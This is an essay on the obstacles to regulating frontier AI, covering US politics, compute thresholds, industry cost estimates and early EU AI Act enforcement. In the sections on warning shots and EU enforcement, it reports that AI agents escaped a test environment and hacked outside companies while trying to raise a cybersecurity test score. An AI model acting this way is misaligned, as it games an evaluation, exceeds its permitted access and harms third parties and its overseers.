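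Olson's argument would be seriously weakened if legislators regularly defeated organised industry, and they have sometimes done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. But in the Senate case the industry needed Congress to pass a new law, and blocking a law is generally easier than passing one.

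Voters can also overcome the problem if they care enough. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites an exit poll from the November 2026 elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. This fits Olson's argument quite well, because a data centre can bring noise and higher electricity bills to a small group of neighbours, who then have good reason to organise. By contrast, the risk that a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon is spread thinly across everybody.

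Some of the costs of regulation would also be spread widely. Axios reported in July 2026 that about 40% of the value of the US stock market was tied to AI, and that a third of American wealth was in those shares. A law that slowed the industry sharply could cost millions of households money, so politicians might hesitate even if no company lobbied them.

### How a bill can fail with majority support

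A bill in Congress has to get past many veto points, stages where a minority or even one person can stop it. Most bills go first to a committee, whose chair decides which ones get a vote. A bill that 70 senators support can sit there until it expires at the end of the Congress.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators had a draft that would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, allowed the government to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Later that month, AI safety talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said that he wanted to move forward and that the delay frustrated him, so both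 sides were willing to act but failed to agree.

AI also touches trade, banking, national security and the courts, so several committees can claim jurisdiction over parts of it. A single AI committee could reduce the number of committee chairs with a say. But Lau and colleagues note reports that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

A bill normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so they will need at least four Republicans even if they all agree. Even 60 votes are not always enough. A bill on children's online safety passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, then died in the House. In early 2026 a later version had 75 Senate co-sponsors from both parties but had not become law, according to Roll Call's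 *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*.

Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and, with at least 259 seats in the House, up to 31 there. President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A federal frontier AI law passed before 2029 will therefore probably need his signature. His administration can also influence state legislatures. A Utah bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the senate majority leader opposing it.

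A bill can also fail because supporters of regulation disagree about its terms. Imagine that 40 senators want strict federal rules that leave stricter state laws in place, 30 want federal rules that override state laws, and 30 want no rules. Seventy senators favour regulation, but neither version passes if the first two groups would each rather have no law than the other's version. The dispute over preemption, or whether federal rules should override state ones, has had something like this effect, and lawmakers had still not settled it in December 2026.

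Veto points matter much less when agreement is broad. The Take It Down Act, which criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, passed the House 409 to 2 in 2025. Veto points also don't explain every country's record. A British government with a large majority in Parliament can pass almost any bill it wants. The government elected in 2024 promised AI regulation but, according to the London think tank Chatham House, concentrated on attracting American investment instead. Fear of losing business seems a better explanation there than legislative procedure.

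### Too early to know, too late to act

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that governments can easily control a new technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and the public depend on it, and control is slow and expensive. An essay in Just Security applies this to AI and adds that most governments worry more about regulating too much than too little, for fear of driving innovation elsewhere.

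China's first rules on AI-generated content show what can happen when a government regulates early. Its regulator issued them on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they covered matters such as labelling synthetic images and text. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, says that ChatGPT almost immediately made the rules inadequate, along with their term "deep synthesis". But China had new rules on generative AI in force by August 2023. Writing the first set too early seems to have done China little harm, and may even have made the second set quicker to write.

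Collingridge himself wanted governments to keep decisions flexible and reversible so they could correct mistakes, rather than try harder to predict harm. California's yearly review of its definitions follows that advice in a small way. How easily a frontier model can be withdrawn depends on how its developer releases it. Anthropic could switch off the two models that the Commerce Department restricted, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so waiting to learn about the harms is much riskier with open-weight models.

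Even on the late side of the dilemma, when people already depend on a technology, governments can sometimes control it. American drivers had relied on leaded petrol for half a century when the government began to phase it out in the 1970s. The phase-out was slow and expensive, as Collingridge would have predicted, but the government completed it in about two decades.

### Regulators with few resources

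A government that passes a law needs people who can enforce it. According to industry estimates, the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026, which Chatham House compares with the €1 billion that the European Union set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Regulators struggle to hire people who could earn far more in industry. Most lack the computing power to test frontier models independently, so they depend on companies to report on themselves or volunteer access.

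These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the problem. Most of the $527 billion pays for buildings and chips, and a regulator does not need to spend a similar amount to inspect AI models. With modest resources, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested leading models, including Chinese ones. Such an office mainly lacks the legal power to demand access.

Governments can also pay to build state capacity. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the FDA's work on new medicines, and an AI regulator could charge developers in the same way. Because underfunding a regulator is a choice, a lack of capacity is a weaker answer than the other obstacles to the charge that governments have hardly tried.

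### Waiting for a disaster

Many safety laws follow a disaster that makes inaction politically impossible. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, for example, both passed quickly once the public knew about the harm.

| | 1938 law | 1962 law |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | A poisonous solvent in a liquid medicine | Thalidomide, mostly outside the United States |
| When the harm became known | October 1937 | November 1961, when the German maker withdrew it |
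| When work in Congress began | 1933 | 1959 |
| President signed the law | June 1938 | October 1962 |
| Time from harm to law | About eight and a half months | About ten and a half months |

In both cases, Congress had worked on drug regulation for years without success until a disaster led it to pass an existing bill. The bill did not have to be about the disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver's effort began in 1959 as an investigation of high drug prices. The law that passed after thalidomide dropped most of his ideas on prices, tightened safety rules and required companies to prove that their medicines worked. Advocates who expect an AI disaster therefore have good reason to write their bills now.

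International rules take longer than national ones. The United States passed a law to control atomic energy within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, but the International Atomic Energy Agency did not begin work until 1957.

Regulation does not always require a disaster. The American aviation industry asked for federal safety rules, which Congress passed in 1926, because it thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without them. But aeroplanes crashed often in those years, so the public could already see the danger.

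The events of 2026 offer a first test for frontier AI. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called such incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). The federal response was an accord between President Trump and six technology companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary.

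By early December, four and a half months had passed since the July incidents, about half the time Congress took to act in 1938, so it is too soon to say that the warning failed. But the drug disasters killed or maimed people whose families could testify, while the main victims in July were companies. Incidents like these may not be enough if governments act only after people die.

### Other industries faced the same obstacles

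People who think a determined government could regulate AI can fairly answer much of this by pointing to drug companies, carmakers and airlines. Those industries also had concentrated interests and could lobby Congress's committees, but governments regulated them anyway. In 1966, after the lawyer Ralph Nader had exposed dangerous car designs, Congress passed a federal car safety law with no votes against it in either chamber, although carmakers were among the most powerful companies in the country.

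But looking only at regulated industries makes success seem more certain than it is. Congress debated a general online privacy law for the first quarter of this century without passing one, and internet companies had similar advantages. The examples show that determined politicians can overcome lobbying and legislative procedure, sometimes with the help of a scandal, but not how often they do.

Precedents such as drug regulation are also weaker on international competition. An American drug law applied to every medicine sold in the United States, wherever the manufacturer was, so it gave foreign companies no advantage there. A law that slows the training of American models could help Chinese developers, at least if they are close behind. The nearest precedent is the 1963 agreement by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to ban most nuclear tests, made the year after the Cuban missile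 crisis.

The other difference is that AI changes faster than medicines did. The 1938 drug law spent five years in Congress before it passed, and medicines changed little in the meantime. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An obstacle that only delays an AI law by five years could mean it passes after the models it was written for are gone.

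## The view that governments are right to hold back

Some people think governments should not regulate frontier AI, or not yet, and that a well-informed official who leaves it alone may be making a sound choice. If they are right, obstacles to regulation are not a problem. Economists, free-market institutes and technology trade associations hold versions of this view. So do some people who take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously but expect governments to make it worse.

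John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is among the most outspoken defenders of this view. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reprints the end of his 2024 essay in *AI, Society, and Democracy*. There he accepts that AI is not perfectly safe and will change society in ways nobody foresees, but he thinks this counts against regulation because officials cannot foresee the changes either. He would rather rely on competition and the rule of law, and on the press, universities and voters to deal with problems as they occur. His historical example is the printing press, in a passage quoted by the blog post *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024). The press arguably led to the Reformation and a century of disastrous wars, but nobody at the time foresaw this, and the Church responded with censorship.

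### Laws that already apply

A criminal who clones an executive's voice and tricks a company into sending $2 million has committed fraud, whatever software was involved. A patient can sue over a faulty device whether or not it contains AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that courts should extend general rules like these case by case. It argues that forecasts about technology are unreliable and that early statutes invite biased enforcement and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center looked to commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet for lessons on how far existing authorities can handle AI.

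This argument works well for harms that resemble familiar ones. It is weaker for very large harms, as Dean Ball conceded in his debate with Tegmark. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most the $50 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion. If it considers only its own money, it will not spend $1 billion on a precaution that would remove the whole risk.

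Victims also have to show what the developer did wrong, and the evidence is usually inside the company. A transparency duty could therefore make ordinary lawsuits work better. Relying on existing law is also a reason to be wary of some industry proposals. Opponents of the failed federal ban on state AI laws argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that its wording would have blocked lawsuits by people injured or defrauded by AI systems.

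### Waiting for evidence

Lawmakers had little harm to cite when they first proposed rules for frontier models. Even Caputo, who wants governments to prepare, conceded in early 2025 that the harms in question had not yet occurred. The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *We do rather love this debate over AI and regulation* argues that people should be able to try everything, and governments should perhaps step in only after someone proves actual harm to others. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* warns that acting on "proposed rather than actual harms" threatens permissionless innovation, the freedom to build things without asking first.

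On a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane said that anyone who wants to regulate should document a market failure, show how a rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. He was mainly answering economists who had called for action on AI and jobs, and his case on jobs is strong, since American unemployment was about 4%. He also compared AI to early aeroplanes, which were dangerous, but no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps. Congress did not pass federal aviation safety rules until 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight.

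Catastrophic risk could pass his test more easily. If a model helps someone release a virus, most of the harm falls on people who neither built nor bought the model, which economists would call a market failure. Early aeroplane crashes, by contrast, mostly killed the people on board. The disagreement is then about how likely such a disaster is, and the answer depends on what counts as evidence.

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues accept that policy should rest on evidence, but they count modelling, simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. The science of testing AI models is too immature for policymakers to insist on randomised trials, as medicine can. They therefore recommend rules that generate evidence, such as duties to disclose safety practices,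 protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. That evidence may even show that existing agencies can deal with a problem without new powers, which would support Cochrane's side.

Waiting does not produce this kind of evidence unless someone collects it. Outsiders can measure unemployment, but only the developer knows how an unreleased model behaved in its tests. California's Senate Bill 53 follows the report's advice, and from January 2027 the state's emergency services office must give legislators a yearly anonymised summary of the safety incidents it has reviewed (details in AGORA's copy of the act). Thin evidence is therefore a much better reason to oppose licensing than to oppose reporting.

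### Compute thresholds as a test case

Another reason to wait is that early rules may settle on the wrong measure, and critics' best example is the compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that regulators chose it because training computation tracks a model's capabilities and risks. President Biden's 2023 order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, which no model on the market had reached at the time, and American lawmakers have mostly copied that figure since. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Michelle Lopes Maldonado says the figure has no strong technical basis.

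A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. Companies can afford more computation each year, so unremarkable models eventually cross it. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who forecast that regulation would come by default.) The table applies both rates to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

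| Years from now | If the need falls 3 times a year | If it falls 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Even at the slow rate, the model falls below California's threshold within a year and below the European Union's within three.

The shift away from pretraining that Caputo described weakens thresholds further. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates this with rough costs. OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, the later phase that refines the model. With new techniques for teaching models to reason, the same post-training budget could achieve the same performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, and the model would appear much smaller under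 a rule that measures computation. Epoch expected training runs to grow again once OpenAI learned to scale up these techniques, so this gap may be temporary.

Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a developer can stay under a training-compute threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, enlarging an existing model, or letting the model do more computation when it answers. The last method needs no extra training. Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts and reasons for longer. None of the threshold regimes the paper compares places any duty on this later computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

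Lawmakers have responded, but not always in the direction critics hoped. The European Union lets a developer above its threshold argue that its model is less capable than the leading ones, and lets the European Commission change the threshold without a new act. California made its threshold harder to change. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments to Senate Bill 53 removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and left a state department to make yearly recommendations instead. Changing the threshold therefore takes a new law. New York's act at first covered distilled models, smaller models that learn by imitating a larger one, but Maldonado reports that the legislature dropped this in March 2026 to match California's wording. That removed one of the few provisions aimed at the problem.

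California has a reason to base its definition on computation. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computation does well on both counts. Maldonado would prefer a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would keep up to date. That would follow the risk more closely, but developers would lose the advance certainty that computation gives. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the research group Institute for Law & AI, describes a compromise in which Congress sets a broad definition and an agency updates the technical details. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper finds pitfalls in regulating either models or uses, and proposes regulating the company as a whole.

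Defenders of compute thresholds claim less for them than critics suppose. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as a measurement of risk. If a harmless model crosses the line, its developer writes some unnecessary reports. Missing a dangerous model below the line is much worse, because nobody examines it. Critics are right that a filter alone cannot prevent this, but they have shown that lawmakers should update the threshold, not that they were wrong to set one.

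Supporters of regulation face a more troubling problem in deciding what would replace thresholds. If capability comes from how people run a model, regulators may need to watch people running it. Ansari examined twenty ways to do this, including checking customers and monitoring their requests. He found that companies already use the technology behind fifteen of them, but he judged none adequate against a state determined to evade them. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on privacy far more than counting the computation in a few large training runs, so libertarians would have more reason to object to the better-aimed rule.

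### The cost of compliance

Rules that cost every company the same amount hurt small companies most. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.01% of the revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion, but 25% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, says that large companies can cope with many different state laws while start-ups cannot, and suggests that readers consider why Anthropic is asking for regulation. Cochrane similarly argues that a company that has spent $100 billion on a model that will be obsolete in months has every reason to want rules that keep competitors out.

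The motive may be real, but California's law is a poor example of the effect. The legislature added a revenue threshold to spare smaller start-ups, first set at $100 million and later raised to $500 million, and companies below it have only light duties. However, a small company with an efficient method could still build a dangerous model. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller developers' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law.

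Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. Most small businesses use AI but do not train frontier models, so laws on frontier developers place no duties on them. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, argues that the cost of regulation would be trivial for trillion-dollar companies and that critics do not estimate it. It adds that China has caught up despite regulating AI more than the United States does.

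### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA is a trade group that, as CFO Dive notes, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

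The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive. CCIA assumes that preemption would raise AI use in consulting, accounting and similar firms by 20%, multiplies the two to get 3%, and applies this to the $1.3 trillion the government would spend on such firms over ten years. The 3% is right only if an extra 20 in every 100 workers start to use AI. If use instead rose by a fifth, say from 40 workers in 100 to 48, the productivity gain would be 1.2% and the saving about $16 billion. For the government to save either amount, the firms would also have to pass on the whole gain in lower prices.

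The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA takes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It phases this gain in over ten years, for a total of about $3.2 trillion, and assumes that the government collects 17.3% of that. The arithmetic is correct, but Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of generative AI, and CCIA credits the entire gain to preemption. This assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for a decade if state laws stayed in place. CCIA itself claims only that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten years.

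Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), the same author, Trevor Wagener, had estimated that the same policy would save less than half as much.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra AI use due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
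| Source of growth forecast | Goldman Sachs | Penn Wharton |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Extra tax | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The May version counted the extra GDP as a flat $120 billion a year. Higher growth normally compounds, so this probably understated what its own forecast implied. Both totals depend on how much of AI's growth one credits to preemption, so neither is much evidence of preemption's effect. If preemption raised the gain by a fifth, the figure CCIA uses for contractors, the extra tax would be $112 billion and the total about $151 billion. If it raised the gain by a twentieth, the total would be about $67 billion.

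CCIA also leaves out the benefits of state laws, such as preventing fraud or accidents. Its list of 131 laws enacted in 2025 covers every kind of AI legislation, so even a sound estimate built on it would show little about the cost of regulating frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast pointed out in November 2026 that the savings figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate. Events since then fit those assumptions poorly. Congress has not preempted the state laws, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have since sold AI on a very large scale.

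### Governments as a source of danger

Cochrane objects most to giving governments power over AI at all. He regards chatbots as a means of communication and calls a system of government approval "catnip for censorship". He predicts that a regulator would start by asking a new model who won the 2020 election. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, David Inserra (2024) makes the free-speech case in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*. The objection applies strongly to a regulator that can block releases and much less to a law like California's, which does not let officials approve a model's answers. Holding back on legislation does not remove the danger. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic rested on powers it already had, and no AI statute limited how it could use them.

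The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that governments would make AI itself more dangerous. He says politicians have little reason to care about a catastrophe, because most of the damage would fall outside their country and after their term, but strong reasons to want better weapons and to protect organised groups from competition. He cites nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power stations while racing to build bombs. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, with strict rules for companies and an arms race in military systems.

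He also warns that successful campaigns can backfire. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which makes US federal agencies study environmental effects before they approve projects, was a victory for environmentalists. According to Tabarrok, it now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar and wind farms, so it slows the switch to clean energy. He thinks a permit system for AI models would probably backfire in a similar way.

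Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied on LessWrong that supporters of regulation know all this and want to try anyway because they think an unregulated race would be worse. He did not want more regulation in general. He would start by requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do. He thought this would make a secret project impossible and would be harder for an industry to twist than a permit system. Richard Ngo, another participant, thought the strictest proposals could cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe.

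Another commenter asked why anyone who distrusts politicians because of their short terms would trust companies, which care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners care about the future because it affects what they can sell their business for. A farmer about to retire will not ruin the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. This incentive works when the buyer would suffer the damage but not when strangers would, and investors cannot profit from correctly pricing a disaster that kills them too.

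Matthew Barnett counted the deaths that delaying AI would allow, which safety advocates often leave out. About 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to save more living people than would die because of the delay. Kokotajlo accepted this threshold but thought that a pause at the right moment would improve the odds by more than ten points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than ten points, and on that estimate a pause could remove far less. The threshold is also as high as 0.7 points only if AI would soon prevent almost all deaths. If it would prevent a tenth of them, the threshold falls to 0.07 points.

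### What waiting can make impossible

Cochrane's advice to react to problems as they occur assumes that governments will still be able to react. Peter Barnett disputes this in *The Closing Window*, which examines what could leave a government unable to restrain AI development even if it later wanted to. He imagines the system a government would need: a ban on training runs above a compute threshold, monitored data centres for all large groups of AI chips, limits on research that would undermine the threshold, and inspections so that rival countries can trust one another. He then lists fifteen developments, in four groups, that could break this system, and rates how hard each development would be to reverse.

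| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Evasion of chip monitoring |
| Compute thresholds | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI and longer reasoning | Training spread across many small sites; failure of limits on research | – |
| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people | – | – |
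| Politics | – | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Building a dangerous model belongs in the first column even if nobody releases it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models fit in about one terabyte, the size of an ordinary computer drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Barnett also thinks there will be no warning beforehand, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or what a model will be able to do until it has been trained.

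He wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in few places, develop ways to monitor chips, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and talk to rivals. He considers these measures cheap, and he does not ask governments to halt development now. Whether the measures are worth the money depends on how likely governments are to need the ability to stop a disaster. Suppose the measures cost $1 billion a year for five years, and that ability would be worth $1 trillion if needed. With a 5% chance of needing it, the ability would be worth $50 billion, far more than the $5 billion spent, but with a 0.1% chance it would be worth only $1 billion.

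The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he works at an institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI. His scheme also depends on compute thresholds, which are weakened by progress that he rates as almost impossible to reverse, so it could provide extra time but not last indefinitely. A sceptic such as Tabarrok would add that laws can be hard to reverse too, and that a government with bad intentions would find a system for tracking every advanced chip useful. Still, the usual case for waiting assumes that delay has no drawbacks, and Barnett shows that it has some even for people who would prefer governments never to use the powers he wants to preserve.

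## What has been attempted outside the United States

In autumn 2025, the LessWrong reader described California's Senate Bill 53 as nearly the only attempt to regulate AI. By then, the European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August, China had required checks on public chatbots for two years, and South Korea had passed a law that would take effect in January 2026. The claim is wrong as a count of laws, but it may still be roughly right about how hard governments have tried, because a law can leave frontier developers alone or go unenforced.

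### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The draft regulated AI by its use, with the strictest rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and included no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models, but negotiators agreed on binding rules the following month.

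The duties apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement.

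Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. It must assess and reduce risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. These duties also apply to open-source developers.

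The Commission can also put a model trained with less computation in this class if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. DeepSeek-R1, which was probably trained with less than half the threshold amount, could therefore still face the full duties. This power answers part of the criticism of compute thresholds, but only if officials notice such models.

The European duty is stricter than California's in that developers must reduce the risk, not just follow their own plans, and the Commission can judge whether they have done enough. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a company can show compliance by following a code of practice. Most of the large American developers signed the code, though Meta refused.

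### What the Commission can do to a developer

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Commission's AI Office can use in turn. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. Finally, it can ask the developer to make changes. The strongest requests listed in the European Commission's *Article 93* are to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The office may negotiate with the developer before making a request, and the Commission can legally bind the developer to any promises it offers.

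The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Christoph puts the maximum penalty for ignoring a request for information at 1% of revenue, but Mondaq's legal briefing *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 3%, which matches Article 101 of the Act.

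None of this is a release gate in Belfield's sense. A developer has to notify the Commission about a powerful model but doesn't need permission to release it, and could notify and release in the same week. The Commission can act after release, which works for a model that runs on the company's own servers but not for an open-weight one.

### From proposal to enforcement

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The European Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, five years and three months after it proposed the law. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

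The Commission's enforcement powers took effect twelve days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Commission first used them in the week of 24 August, as its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, dates the first letters to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and describes the AI Office's approach before then as very cooperative.

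According to Mondaq, some of the letters asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor a model after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. The letters come before any formal investigation, but they are legally binding demands, and a company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

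In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the new questions covered how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

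On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The case may be difficult because the Act exempts some research and the models escaped while the companies were testing them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

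After four months, the AI Office had asked many questions, but it had not publicly ordered a change to any model or fined anyone. Whether that is slow depends on the comparison. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. It did not fine X until December 2025, almost two years later. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic opened in January 2027 and took as long, a fine would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved would probably be obsolete.

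Supporters of the Act want the office to move faster. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, asked the Commission to use every power it has, including removing models from the market. The signatories also worried that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted officials to be able to check figures such as the computation used in training. The Commission has to weigh these demands against President Trump's threats. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, he accused the EU of robbing American companies.

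### What the European Union postponed

The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses but not its duties on frontier developers, so reports that it "delayed the AI Act" can mislead. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives August 2028 as the date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

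The official reason for the change is that the technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise companies and check their products, according to the opening paragraphs of the law that made it, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Companies would have had to comply without knowing what compliance involved. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

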